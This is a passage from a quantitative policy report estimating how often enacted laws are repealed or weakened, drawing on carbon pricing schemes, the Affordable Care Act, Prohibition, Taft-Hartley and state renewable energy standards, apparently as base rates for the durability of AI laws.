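Five of the 13 endings are mergers or successions. Emitters in those places still faced a carbon price afterward, so counting these as repeals would be misleading. Alberta's 2020 change is the most debatable of the five, because a government hostile to carbon pricing made it and companies welcomed parts of the new design. Excluding all five leaves seven reversals, or eight with Baja California.

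Ontario and Alberta, both coded as "abolished," each repealed their own carbon-pricing law outright, but federal pricing reached consumers in Ontario in April 2019 and in Alberta in January 2020. Opponents of those laws therefore got little relief from carbon pricing until 2025, despite winning repeal. A count of emitters who permanently stopped paying would exclude both cases, but they belong in a count of repealed laws because a state legislature that repeals an AI law can't rely on a national government to replace it with a similar one.

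Canada first disabled its federal fuel charge. After Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, his government set the charge to zero from April 1 by regulation, while the law authorizing it was still in force. The government then introduced a bill to repeal the charge. The World Bank lists the charge as abolished, which seems to describe the government's intent better than "disabled".

Counting from the database's start dates, the 100 schemes had spent about 950 scheme-years in force by 2026, so the hazard of reversal is

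8 reversals ÷ 950 scheme-years = 0.008, or 0.8% a year.

At that rate, about 8% of schemes would be reversed within ten years. Counting all 13 endings would raise the rate to 1.4% a year and the ten-year share to 13%. The usual 95% interval for eight events is about 0.4% to 1.7% a year, but the true uncertainty is wider because that interval assumes the reversals happened independently. Four of them took effect on the same day, April 1, 2025, and three of those four followed from a single federal decision or the political shift behind it.

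Schemes also seem less likely to be reversed as they age, as is true of federal programs and landmark laws in the United States. Schemes in their first decade had six or seven reversals in about 640 scheme-years, or roughly 1% a year, which is also the rate at which young US federal programs end. Older schemes had one reversal, that of British Columbia's tax, in about 310 scheme-years, or 0.3% a year. Because this second rate is based on a single case, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

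Of the 87 schemes now in force, 38 started in 2020 or later, so there has been little time to reverse them. The simple 8% share is therefore too low as an estimate of how many schemes will eventually be reversed.

A count of schemes also gives equal weight to the EU's trading system and Minneapolis's carbon fee, which covers 1% of the city's emissions. Canada's fuel charge was one of the world's biggest sources of carbon revenue. Global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada ended the charge, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

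### Reversals that the database misses

The World Bank's database has a single row for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a trading system for power plants in the northeastern United States that began in 2009. Each state joins through its own law or regulation, so a state can leave while the system continues, and the database won't record the departure.

Two states have left the system after taking part in it. After conservative activists campaigned for withdrawal, New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, announced in 2011 that the state would leave at the end of that year. New Jersey rejoined under his successor in 2020, after eight years outside the system. Virginia joined in 2021. Its next governor, Glenn Youngkin, had promised to withdraw, and his appointees to the state's air pollution board repealed the regulation that implemented the system there. Virginia left at the end of 2023.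 In November 2024, a state judge ruled that the board had no authority to repeal the regulation, because the legislature had required the state to take part. Both exits count as "disabled" because officials stopped applying the underlying law while it stayed on the books.

Eleven states have taken part in the system, for a total of about 165 state-years. There were two exits in that time, so the exit rate was 1.2% a year, close to the rate for carbon prices in general.

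Pennsylvania adopted a regulation in 2022 to join the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but a court blocked it before any power plant had to buy a permit. In November 2025, the legislature ended the effort as part of a budget deal. Opponents had clearly won, but a count that tracks schemes from the day they take effect would exclude this case because the scheme never came into force in Pennsylvania. The same rule would exclude an AI law that a court blocked before its start date.

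The database also misses a few restarts and substitutions. Nova Scotia replaced its trading system with an industrial scheme, but the database has a single row for the province, with the older system's start date. An Oregon court struck down the state's program on procedural grounds in December 2023, and regulators adopted it again a year later, but the database lists it as starting in 2025. Adding New Jersey, Virginia and Oregon to the reversals would raise the yearly rate from 0.8% to a little over 1%.

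The database also doesn't record weakening. In the best-known example, "yellow vest" protesters blocked roads across France in late 2018 over the cost of fuel, and the government dropped a carbon tax increase planned for January 2019. The tax is still about €45 a ton, roughly its 2018 level, so it belongs under "weakened or postponed". Nobody seems to have counted how many of the other 86 schemes governments have frozen, cut or filled with exemptions, so the share still operating as enacted is unknown, though it is certainly lower than 87%.

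### Repeal drives that failed

Opponents of carbon pricing have twice asked US state voters to stop it, and both times they lost by a wide margin.

California passed a law in 2006 that required the state to cut its emissions to 1990 levels by 2020, and regulators planned an emissions trading system to help meet the target. Proposition 23 would have suspended the law until the state's unemployment rate had stayed at 5.5% or lower for a full year. Unemployment was then above 12% and had rarely met that condition, so the suspension could have lasted many years. Two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, provided much of the money for the campaign supporting the proposition. Opponents, including environmental groups and clean technology investors, raised about three times as much as supporters. Voters rejected the proposition in November 2010 by about 62% to 38%.

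For coding, it matters that the vote on Proposition 23 came before California's trading system started in 2012. The proposition targeted the law behind the system, and no one had yet paid a carbon price under it. The vote shows that a climate law can survive a repeal drive in a deep recession, but not how voters would have reacted to higher bills. Legal Planet's *Australia’s repeal of its carbon tax* credits the law's survival to a network of interest groups built up by California's policies, and suggests that Australia may have gone too far too fast.

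Washington State's vote is a better test of whether voters will keep a carbon price they are already paying. The state's trading system began in January 2023 and covers transport fuels, and opponents blamed it for high gasoline prices. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, financed a petition for Initiative 2117, which would have repealed the law and banned state agencies from setting up a similar system. Environmental groups, tribes and several large companies campaigned against it, arguing that repeal would take money from transport and clean air projects. In November 2024 voters rejected the initiative, again by about 62% to 38%. The system is still running, with a price of US$65 a ton, and raised US$1.6 billion in 2025.

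Elections have also saved carbon prices, at least for a while. British Columbia's left-wing opposition, the New Democratic Party, campaigned in the 2009 provincial election on a promise to scrap the carbon tax and lost. The tax lasted another 16 years, until a New Democratic government ended it. Canada's Conservatives campaigned against the new federal fuel charge in 2019 and lost, and the Supreme Court upheld the federal law in 2021. In New Hampshire, legislators voted in 2011 to leave the regional trading system, but the governor vetoed the bill.

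### How often repeal drives succeeded

The table lists the carbon prices that clearly faced a repeal drive and the occasion that tested each drive. It includes state memberships in the regional trading system. It leaves out France, where protesters first targeted a tax increase, and Saskatchewan and the Northwest Territories, where governments acted without a distinct campaign against their own schemes.

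| Target | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's tax | 2009 election | Intact |
| California's climate law | Proposition 23, 2010 | Intact |
| New Jersey's membership | Governor's decision, 2011 | Disabled until 2020 |
| New Hampshire's membership | Governor's veto, 2011 | Intact |
| Australia's tax | 2013 election | Abolished in 2014 |
| Ontario's trading system | 2018 election | Abolished in 2018 |
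| Alberta's consumer levy | 2019 election | Abolished in 2019 |
| Canada's fuel charge | 2019 election | Intact |
| Virginia's membership | Governor's campaign, 2022–2023 | Disabled at the end of 2023 |
| Washington's trading system | Initiative 2117, 2024 | Intact |
| Canada's fuel charge | Campaign before the 2025 election | Abolished in 2025 |
| British Columbia's tax | Campaign in 2024–2025 | Abolished in 2025 |

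Opponents succeeded in 7 of these 12 tests, or 58%. Some targets faced more than one test, so the share of targets undone, 7 of 10, is a better measure of a law's eventual fate. Leaving out the three state memberships, the share is 5 of 7. With so few cases, the 95% interval around 7 of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%.

The ten targets spent a combined 70 years or so in force before they were undone or the count ended in 2026. They were undone at a rate of about 10% a year, more than ten times the rate for all carbon prices. Six of the seven that were undone fell within about six years of taking effect.

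These figures are probably too high, because the repeal of a national tax gets worldwide coverage, while a failed motion in a provincial parliament may be reported only in the local press. If another ten of the surviving schemes had faced uncataloged repeal drives, the share undone would fall from 70% to 35%. Finding them would mean searching party platforms and legislative records in dozens of countries, most of which don't publish in English. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to treat 8% as the low end for a carbon price over its first ten years and 70% as the high end for one with a serious campaign against it.

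The gap between the two rates also doesn't show that campaigns cause repeal, because opponents had good reasons to choose these targets. For example, Gillard introduced a tax she had previously ruled out, and Ontario's governing party was very unpopular by 2018 for reasons that had little to do with carbon pricing.

In every successful drive, a government carried out the repeal. In Australia, Ontario and Alberta, a party that had promised repeal won power and kept the promise. Canada's federal charge and British Columbia's tax ended without a change of governing party. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years against the federal charge under the slogan "axe the tax" and led in the polls, and the Liberals dropped it before facing voters. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had said during the 2024 provincial campaign that he would end the consumer tax if the federal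 government stopped requiring one. Opponents can therefore get a law repealed without winning an election if its defenders come to believe that keeping it will lead to their defeat.

### Did charges on consumers fall more often than charges on industry?

People who follow Canadian politics often conclude that a carbon price is safe from abolition if only companies pay it directly, and the count of Canadian schemes supports them. Seven of the country's 19 schemes were fuel charges that households paid directly, and all seven have ended. Ten priced only industrial emissions, and three of those have ended. Alberta replaced two of the three with another industrial scheme, so only Saskatchewan's ended without a successor. The other two schemes, in Quebec and Ontario, were broad trading systems that covered both fuel and industry, and only Quebec's survives.

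The seven consumer charges weren't seven independent tests, because three of them merged into the federal charge and a fourth ended along with it. Comparing consumer charges with industrial prices within the same government is more convincing. The federal government, British Columbia and Alberta each had both, under the same leaders and facing the same voters. All three ended the consumer charge and kept some form of the industrial price. The federal government had returned most of the money from its fuel charge to households as a regular rebate, but this evidently didn't make the charge popular enough to keep.

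But the pattern does not hold outside Canada. Whether a carbon price is a tax or a trading system is only a rough guide to whether it falls on consumers or industry, but taxes more often fall on fuel that households buy. If the pattern held, a larger share of taxes than of trading systems should have ended. Outside Canada, 1 of 48 taxes has ended (2%), compared with 1 of 33 trading systems (3%). Nearly 20 of the national carbon taxes cover transport, and all of these are still in force. Finland has had one since 1990. Sweden and Norway have had theirs since 1991 and now charge more than US$150 a ton. Voters in Washington State also kept a trading system that raised the price of gasoline.

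Australia is the clearest exception to the Canadian pattern. Its carbon price was formally an industrial scheme, which applied to a few hundred large emitters and exempted household car fuel. Abbott still campaigned against it as a tax on every family's electricity bill. Charging companies rather than consumers may make a law harder to attack, but it gives little protection if opponents can persuade voters that they are paying anyway.

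## What did the repeal drive against the Affordable Care Act undo?

Unlike a carbon price, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 is a bundle of programs, rules and taxes, and its opponents did much better against some parts than others. In its first decade, the act as a whole survived more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress and over 2,000 legal challenges, according to the legal scholar Scheffler (2024). But Congress has abolished five of ten main parts and disabled a sixth, and only one of the ten still operates as enacted.

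### How the individual mandate worked

The individual mandate took effect in stages from 2014 to 2016 (Eibner 2018). By 2016 an uninsured adult owed the larger of $695 or 2.5% of household income above the tax-filing threshold, capped at the average price of a basic plan. People paid the penalty with their income tax. Congress barred the IRS from prosecuting people who refused to pay or seizing their property, so the agency mostly collected by reducing refunds. Healthcare Economist's *Did the individual mandate work?* summarizes a 2021 study by Lurie and colleagues, which found that people paid less than half the statutory amount for each month without insurance.

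The law's designers wanted insurers to accept everyone and to stop charging sick people more. Those two rules alone would let healthy people wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100 people, half of whom cost $2,000 a year and half $8,000. If it must charge them all the same price, it needs $5,000 from each. If half of the healthy customers decide this is too much and leave, the average cost of those remaining rises to $6,000, which drives out more healthy people in what economists call a death spiral. Once all the healthy customers have left, the price is $8,000.

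They had real examples to worry about, because several states had imposed such rules without a mandate. New York's premiums soared before its market stabilized, and Kentucky's market went through a far more destructive spiral, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Massachusetts combined the rules with subsidies and a mandate in 2006, and Scheffler cites analyses that found its mandate essential to raising enrollment.

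Barack Obama also argued that insured families were already paying for the uninsured. In a 2009 speech quoted by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he put the cost of unpaid emergency care at about $1,000 per family. Mayhew and Yan report that he had opposed a mandate in the 2008 primaries, partly because his campaign's polling suggested it would lose votes.

### From the Supreme Court to the tax law

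Twenty-six states sued to overturn the act. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress could not impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce, but could impose the penalty as a tax. Chief Justice John Roberts reportedly changed his mind during deliberations, and without his vote the Court might have struck down the whole act.

The same ruling did more lasting damage to Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income people. The act required states to extend Medicaid to all adults earning up to 138% of the federal poverty level, and a state that refused risked losing its existing federal Medicaid money. The Court held this threat unconstitutional, which made the expansion optional. Ten states still hadn't adopted it in July 2023. About two million poor people there had no affordable coverage, because they earned too little to qualify for the act's subsidies for private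 insurance.

Congress held many repeal votes that could not succeed while Obama was president. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts more than fifty in 2013–2016 alone. One bill reached him in January 2016, and he vetoed it. It would have ended the mandate's penalty, the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion.

Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency from January 2017. The House passed a repeal bill in May, but on July 28 the Senate rejected a much narrower one by 51 votes to 49. Three Republicans voted against it, most famously John McCain. This "skinny repeal" would have ended the penalty for individuals and suspended the one for employers. Several senators who voted for it said they did not want it to become law and hoped only to open negotiations with the House on a broader bill.

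In December, the same Congress set the individual mandate's penalty to zero as part of a tax law. The mandate was easier to attack there for two reasons. In remarks that AJMC, a managed-care journal, reproduced, Senator Tom Cotton argued that the mandate belonged in a tax bill because the Supreme Court had called it a tax. Ending it would also save money, since fewer people would sign up for subsidized insurance. *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate*, a cost estimate for Congress by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), put the savings at $338 billion over ten years. *Repealing Individual Mandate Would Do Less To Chip Away At Deficit Than CBO First Projected*, from KFF Health News, reported that Republicans were looking for ways to pay for tax cuts.

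The most unpopular part of the act therefore ended with little public fight. According to Scheffler, less than a third of Americans knew in early 2018 that Congress had ended the penalty.

Opponents then used the disabled mandate to challenge the rest of the act. Texas and other Republican-led states argued that a mandate with no penalty was no longer a tax and was therefore unconstitutional, and that the rest of the act had to be struck down with it. A federal judge agreed in December 2018. The Yale Law Journal article *Reading the ACA's Findings* (2020) calls this a misreading, because the passage the challengers relied on concerned one subsection of a law with ten titles. In testimony to a House committee, Gluck (2019) cited an Urban Institute estimate that 19.9 million people would lose coverage in the first year if the act were struck down. In June 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the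 case 7 to 2, holding that a requirement nobody could enforce had not harmed the challengers.

Voters punished House members of both parties for their votes on the act. Mayhew and Yan cite studies finding that Democrats who had voted for the act did worse in the 2010 election than those who had opposed it, other things equal, and that Republicans who had voted for repeal did worse in 2018 than the 20 who had not.

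### What happened when the penalty ended

In November 2017, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that repealing the individual mandate would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027. It expected nearly the same result if Congress ended only the penalty. CBO also expected premiums for people who buy their own insurance to be about 10% higher than otherwise, but it thought these markets would stay stable almost everywhere. It was still revising its methods and warned that the revised estimates of these effects would probably be smaller.

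The actual losses were smaller. The Manhattan Institute cites two Census Bureau surveys for 2019, one showing a million more uninsured people than the year before and the other a million fewer. It contrasts these with an earlier CBO forecast of 16 million, which is unfair because that figure was for 2026, after people had had years to react. The forecast of 4 million for 2019 is the right one to test, and it also looks too high.

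Year-to-year changes in coverage don't measure the effect of ending the penalty, because jobs, incomes and other policies were changing too. For example, Medical Xpress' *Two million lost health coverage, thousands died prematurely in Trump's first 3 years* (2020) reports that the number of uninsured people rose by about 2.3 million between 2016 and 2019, but the penalty was still in force for the first two of those three years.

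Comparing states is more informative, because some kept or created their own mandates. A study by American University researchers, described by InsuranceNewsNet, made this comparison using a sample of 214,821 lower-income adults. It found that where no state mandate applied, the end of the federal penalty raised the yearly chance of becoming uninsured by 0.5 percentage points, or 24%. These figures imply a small rise, from about 2.1% to 2.6%.

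CBO analysts Hong and Hopkins (2026) have since reached a similar view in *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections*. They conclude that the mandate had a very small effect on enrollment, which they define as a change of less than one percentage point, and that CBO had projected a much larger one. But the United States has roughly 270 million people under 65, so an effect just below one point could still mean more than two million people without insurance.

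The mandate had some effect while it was enforced. Lurie and colleagues found that people clearly responded to the penalty despite its weak collection. According to a summary by Brookings, a think tank, Matthew Fiedler found that the uninsured rate also fell after 2013 among people with incomes above four times the poverty level, who did not qualify for subsidies. He attributes much of this drop to the mandate. However, most people who bought insurance through the act's marketplaces did receive subsidies, which gave them a reason to stay after the penalty ended.

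The effect on premiums is harder to isolate. Scheffler reads the evidence as showing that premiums rose, but in October 2017 the Trump administration had also stopped reimbursing insurers for discounts they still had to give poorer customers. *The impact of terminating cost-sharing reductions payments on health insurance plan choices* explains that insurers raised premiums to cover the cost. The death spiral never came. The market remained fairly stable and profitable, according to an analysis by the health research group KFF reported in Advisory Board's *Eliminating the individual mandate penalty didn't cause an insurance market 'death spiral'* (2020). Subsidies rise with premiums, which shielded most customers from increases that might otherwise have driven healthy people away.

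Penalties for going uninsured also survive in part of the country. According to Rough Notes' *The Missing Mandate That May Not Be Missed*, Massachusetts has had its own since 2006, New Jersey and the District of Columbia adopted one in 2018, and California and Rhode Island followed in 2019. About one American in six lives in these places. The federal mandate still counts as disabled, but its opponents achieved less than one would conclude from federal law alone.

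### Counting by provision

The table codes ten main parts of the act as they stood in December 2026.

| Part of the act | What happened | Coded as |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mandate | Congress set the penalty to zero from 2019 | Disabled |
| Employer mandate | The Obama administration delayed it by one year, or two for midsized firms; now in force | Weakened or postponed |
| Medicaid expansion | The Supreme Court made it optional in 2012; Congress added work requirements in 2025 | Weakened or postponed |
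| Marketplaces and subsidies | Congress narrowed eligibility for subsidies in 2025 | Weakened or postponed |
| Insurance rules | Insurers still have to accept sick people and can't charge them more | Intact |
| Long-term care program | Congress repealed it in 2013, before anyone had enrolled | Abolished |
| Medicare payment board | Congress repealed it in 2018, before it had any members | Abolished |
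| Tax on medical devices | Congress suspended it, then repealed it in 2019 | Abolished |
| Tax on health insurers | Congress suspended it twice, then repealed it in 2019 | Abolished |
| Tax on costly employer plans | Congress delayed it twice, then repealed it in 2019 before it began | Abolished |

Six of the ten parts were abolished or disabled, all within ten years of enactment. Together the ten parts spent about 115 years on the books before they were undone or the count ended, so the hazard was

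6 endings ÷ 115 part-years = 0.052, or about 5% a year.

The act as a whole has remained in force for almost 17 years, so its observed hazard is zero. The 5% estimate is also less certain than one based on six events would normally be, because Congress repealed all three taxes in a single law.

The share depends heavily on which parts are on the list. Scheffler's article is about the act's "ghosts", the provisions that courts or Congress removed or shrank, so a list taken from it would contain nothing else. It adds three to those in the table:

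- The Supreme Court allowed wide exemptions from the rule that employers' insurance must cover contraception.
- Congress cut the funding for new nonprofit insurers from $6 billion to $2.4 billion and turned grants into loans. Only three of the original 23 were left by September 2023.
- Congress never funded a commission on shortages of health workers, and its members have never met.

Other parts get little attention because nothing much happened to them. They include two taxes on people with high incomes, a center that tests new ways of paying for care, and better drug coverage in Medicare, the public program for older people. With these four and Scheffler's three, the list would have 17 parts, of which eight, or 47%, were abolished or disabled. A count of every section in the act would surely give a much lower figure.

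A count of the surviving parts also understates their importance. In 2024, CBO projected that the Medicaid expansion and the marketplace subsidies would cost $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2034 and cover about 28 million people in an average year, according to Hong and Hopkins. Scheffler cites an estimate that repealing the three taxes will cost the government about $375 billion over ten years. Opponents removed many of the act's ways of raising or saving money, but most of its spending on coverage was still in place when the repeal drive ended.

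### Who undid each part?

The repeal drive did not cause all six endings. The long-term care program failed because of its design. Joining was voluntary, so the people most likely to join were those most likely to need care. Yet most members would have paid only about $30 a month in premiums, and the program was supposed to stay solvent for 75 years without tax money. Obama's own health secretary told Congress in October 2011 that she saw no workable way to start it.

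Industry groups led the campaigns against the three taxes, and many of them did not want to repeal the rest of the act. Employers, insurers and labor unions formed an alliance against the 40% tax on costly employer health plans. In 2015, 101 health economists signed a letter defending that tax, but it had few other supporters. The device tax was expected to raise $20 billion over ten years, and one manufacturers' association spent $1.2 million on lobbying in 2015 and 2016. Liberal Democrats from states with large device industries, including Elizabeth Warren and Amy Klobuchar, supported repealing the device tax.

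The Medicare payment board had broader opposition. Doctors and hospitals feared that it would cut their payments, and conservatives attacked it as a "death panel", although the act barred it from rationing care. So of the six, only the individual mandate was ended mainly by people trying to repeal the whole act.

In *What's Left of the Affordable Care Act?*, Levy, Ying and Bagley (2020) similarly found most of the act intact after ten years. They attribute the important changes mainly to flaws in the act's design and pressure from interest groups. They think lawsuits did less damage than people commonly suppose, except to the Medicaid expansion.

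Congress suspended or delayed each of the three taxes before repealing it. The tax on costly plans was due to start in 2018, but Congress delayed it twice, to 2022, and then repealed it in 2019. A study that ended in 2018 would have coded all three taxes as "weakened or postponed". Delay may therefore be a step toward repeal, although the employer mandate was also delayed and is still in force.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

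In July 2025, eight years after the repeal drive failed in the Senate, Congress passed a budget law that made the largest cut to the Medicaid expansion since 2012. The law requires many adults covered by the expansion to work, study or volunteer, starting by January 2027. States must also check these enrollees' eligibility every six months instead of every year.

Hong and Hopkins report CBO's estimate that 2.9 million people will lose coverage in 2034 because they neither meet the work requirement nor qualify for an exception. CBO expects another 2.8 million people who do meet the requirement or qualify for an exception to lose coverage because the rule adds steps to the application. The total of 5.7 million is about two-fifths of the 13.5 million adults CBO had expected the Medicaid expansion to cover in an average year, although the two figures come from different projections. CBO also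 expects about 10% of expansion enrollees to lose coverage after the first six-month check, most of them for reasons such as missed paperwork.

CBO was wrong about the mandate, so these forecasts deserve some doubt, but they rest on better evidence. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018 and 2019, coverage through Medicaid and the marketplaces fell by more than 10 percentage points in the affected age group, relative to other ages and states. Georgia expected 25,000 people to join a new program with a work requirement in its first year, but only 4,300 did.

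Marketplace subsidies shrank too. Congress had increased them in 2021, and enrollment reached a record 24.2 million in 2025, according to *Coverage Retention and Plan Switching Following Switches From a Zero- to a Positive-Premium Plan*. The increase expired at the end of 2025. Customers lost money, but the subsidies mostly returned to the formula in the 2010 act, so the expiration isn't a cut to the law as enacted. The table codes the subsidies as weakened because the 2025 law ended them for some people who were eligible under the original act, including many legal immigrants.

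Republicans made these changes without reviving the campaign for full repeal. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Confronts 2026 Lacking Health Vision 15 Years Into Obamacare* (2025) reported that they still had no agreed health plan of their own at the end of 2025. The studies of federal laws and programs suggest that the risk of outright repeal may well fall as a law ages, but a law that is safe from repeal can still lose much of its effect.

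### Prohibition and the Taft–Hartley Act

The other two repeal drives that Mayhew and Yan studied ended very differently. Mayhew and Yan chose all three partly because each drew exceptional press coverage and partly because a major party had called for each repeal in its national platform. Democrats called for an end to Prohibition in 1932 and for repeal of all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act nine times between 1948 and 1980. Republicans called for repeal of the Affordable Care Act in 2012 and 2016.

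Party platforms since 1900 have promised to repeal several dozen other measures. Those measures would make a better reference class than these three, because parties make such promises before anyone knows whether the repeal will succeed. Mayhew and Yan use the list only to support their choice of cases and don't calculate how many of the measures were repealed, which would require tracing each one.

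Prohibition began with the Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919 and which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. Undoing it took another constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. That is much harder than repealing a statute, but Prohibition's opponents succeeded in 14 years.

States had largely disabled Prohibition before it was abolished. The federal government relied on them to help enforce it, and nearly all passed laws to do so, but few provided much money. In 1926, state legislatures spent eight times as much on enforcing fish and game laws as on enforcing Prohibition. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, and Nevada, Montana and Wisconsin followed later in the decade. Then the Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol more attractive. Congress proposed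 repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it within the year. Six states kept their own bans, and the last of these, in Mississippi, lasted until 1966.

The drive against the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 has never succeeded. Democrats won large majorities in 1948 and tried to repeal the whole act, but most members of both houses had voted for it in 1947 and did not change their minds. Section 14(b) of the act lets states ban contracts that require workers to join a union. These bans, known as right-to-work laws, make it harder for unions to collect dues. In 1965 the House voted to repeal that section alone, but a filibuster stopped the bill in the Senate.

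By 2023, 26 states had right-to-work laws, up from about a dozen when Congress passed the act. Mayhew and Yan cite an estimate that these laws reduce the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points, which would help explain why the party kept asking for repeal. Unions and their allies now fight these laws mostly in the states. Virginia legislators, for instance, filed a bill to repeal their state's law in the 2026 session, according to Bloomberg Government's *Punching In*.

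Counting parts of measures instead of whole measures changes the result only for the Affordable Care Act. Section 14(b) is a single clause, so opponents had little to trim.

### A repeal within seventeen months

Congress undid the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act much faster. It had passed the law in June 1988 with large majorities from both parties, and Ronald Reagan signed it on July 1. The law limited what Medicare patients had to pay for hospital stays and doctors' services, and added coverage for prescription drugs.

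Older people had to pay for all of these benefits themselves. Everyone in Medicare paid a higher monthly premium, and those with higher incomes also owed a surcharge of up to $800 a person for 1989. Many of the people who owed the most already had similar coverage from a former employer. The surcharge started before several of the benefits, including most of the drug coverage, which was not due to start until 1991.

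Groups representing older people flooded Congress with complaints, and in October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal. President George H. W. Bush signed the repeal in December. It abolished the main benefits and the surcharge but kept some provisions that helped poorer patients through Medicaid.

This drive is not among Mayhew and Yan's three, probably because it ended so quickly. News coverage builds up over years of conflict, so a list based on coverage tends to miss laws that opponents remove at the first attempt. Adding this drive would raise the success rate of major repeal drives from one in three to two in four.

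## What happened when one campaign attacked similar laws in many states or cities?

Groups of similar laws give a better estimate of how often opponents undo laws than a handful of famous repeal campaigns does. When 30 states have passed roughly the same law, all 30 can be counted, including those where the law survived without attracting attention. The states often share the same opponents and even the same model repeal bill, so their outcomes are easier to compare than those of a carbon tax and a ban on alcohol.

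Counting by family has two weaknesses. Laws in a family don't fall independently, as with Canada's carbon prices. Opponents who win in one state gain confidence in the next, and a single decision in Washington can affect every state at once. People also tend to study a family because some of its laws fell, so the literature probably leaves out families with no repeals.

### Renewable electricity standards

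A renewable electricity standard requires power suppliers to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. In October 2012 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted one that would repeal these standards. The Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank, helped write it, according to The Washington Post's *Climate skeptic group works to reverse renewable energy mandates*. At the time, 29 states and the District of Columbia had binding standards. West Virginia's looser "alternative energy" standard, which utilities could meet with natural gas and some kinds of coal, brings the total to 31 laws.

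The campaign began badly. No state repealed its standard, lowered its percentage or gave utilities more time in the 2013 sessions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable Energy Incentives Survive Lobby Attack* (2013). In Kansas, a Republican legislator who disliked energy mandates helped block a rollback because the wind industry had brought jobs to the state. The chief executive of Duke Energy, then the country's largest electric utility, publicly opposed a repeal bill in North Carolina.

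Opponents won their first clear victory in June 2014, when Ohio froze its renewable energy standard for two years. The legislature had passed the standard in 2008 with almost no opposition from either party (Taraska and Cassady 2015, *Efforts to Repeal or Weaken Renewable Energy Schedules in the States*). In February 2015, West Virginia became the first state to repeal its standard. Kansas replaced its standard with a voluntary goal that May. Kansas's standard counts as "abolished" because a voluntary goal requires nothing.

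Advocates on the two sides drew opposite conclusions from these events. The American Energy Alliance, which campaigned for repeal, published *State Renewable Mandates Falling Like Dominoes*. The Clean Energy States Alliance's *An Unexpected Renewable Energy Trend* pointed out that most of the significant changes states had made were new or stronger standards. The second description was more accurate at the time, and the next repeal, in Montana, didn't come until 2021. But the campaign's early failures didn't reliably predict later results either. *Power politics* (Stokes 2015), a dissertation on state energy policy, listed Kansas among the states that had held off their opponents, but Kansas repealed its standard that same year.

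Texas passed a repeal in 2023, although a requirement for solar power continued until September 2025. In March 2026 the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, voted unanimously to repeal renewable energy rules it had adopted in 2006. The commission argued in *ACC Votes to Eliminate Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff (REST) Rules* (2026) that the state no longer needed the mandates and that their cost was no longer justified. Barbose (2026), in *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*, counts this as a repeal. However, the repeal is in dispute because the state attorney general's office later disapproved the package, and in late May the commission asked its lawyers to look for ways to respond (*ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff*, 2026).

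Counting Arizona, five of the 31 laws have been abolished, or 16%. Without it the share is 13%. Barbose's total of 27 states with standards in 2026 matches this history: the original 29 lost Kansas, Montana, Texas and Arizona, and gained Vermont and Virginia. (West Virginia was never among the 29.) The 31 laws spent about 390 law-years in force between the start of the campaign and mid-2026, so the hazard was

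5 repeals ÷ 390 law-years = 0.013, or 1.3% a year.

That is slightly above the rate for carbon prices, and implies that about 12% of standards would be abolished within ten years.

Counting only formal repeals leaves out Ohio, which did more damage to its renewable energy standard than Kansas did. A 2019 law cut Ohio's final target from 12.5% to 8.5% and subsidized struggling nuclear and coal plants. The next year, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House with taking bribes to pass it. The *Short Circuiting Policy Book Review* from Columbia University's Earth Institute (2020) describes the law as a repeal of Ohio's clean energy standards, but the renewable standard continued at the lower level, so the law should be coded as "weakened or postponed". According to Stokes and Breetz (2018), in *Politics in the U.S. energy transition*, the repeal in Kansas was largely symbolic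 because utilities had already met the target, but the rollbacks in Ohio and West Virginia did hold back new wind power.

#### Which standards did opponents attack?

The model bill was aimed at every state with a standard, but legislators did not introduce it everywhere. The Center for the New Energy Economy at Colorado State University listed every bill on the subject in *Summary of State Renewable Portfolio Standard Legislation in 2014* and in the 2015 edition. Its lists show that 21 of the 31 standards faced at least one rollback bill in 2014 or the first months of 2015. Five of the 21 standards known to have been attacked (24%) were later abolished, and none of the other ten were.

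This probably overstates what the attacks achieved. The ten places without a rollback bill include California, New York and Massachusetts, where a repeal bill would have had no chance. The center also defined rollbacks broadly, including letting large hydroelectric dams count as renewable, so some of the 21 standards faced only a mild attack.

Nearly all the bills failed. Of the 40 rollback bills that the center counted in 2014 and early 2015, states had enacted three by April 2015, and only one of those was a repeal. Pew reports a similar result for 2011 and 2012, when states passed five of 50 major bills to weaken the standards. These counts make the standards look safer than they were, because opponents who lost in one session could try again in the next, as they did in Kansas for three years, and needed to win only once.

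Stokes argues that the success of repeal efforts depended more on the balance of power between interest groups than on shifts in public opinion or party control. In her later book, reviewed in the Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, she adds that interest groups often misjudge a law when legislators pass it. They organize against it once its effects become clear, then apply those lessons in other states. This would explain why Ohio's standard passed almost unanimously but came under attack only a few years later.

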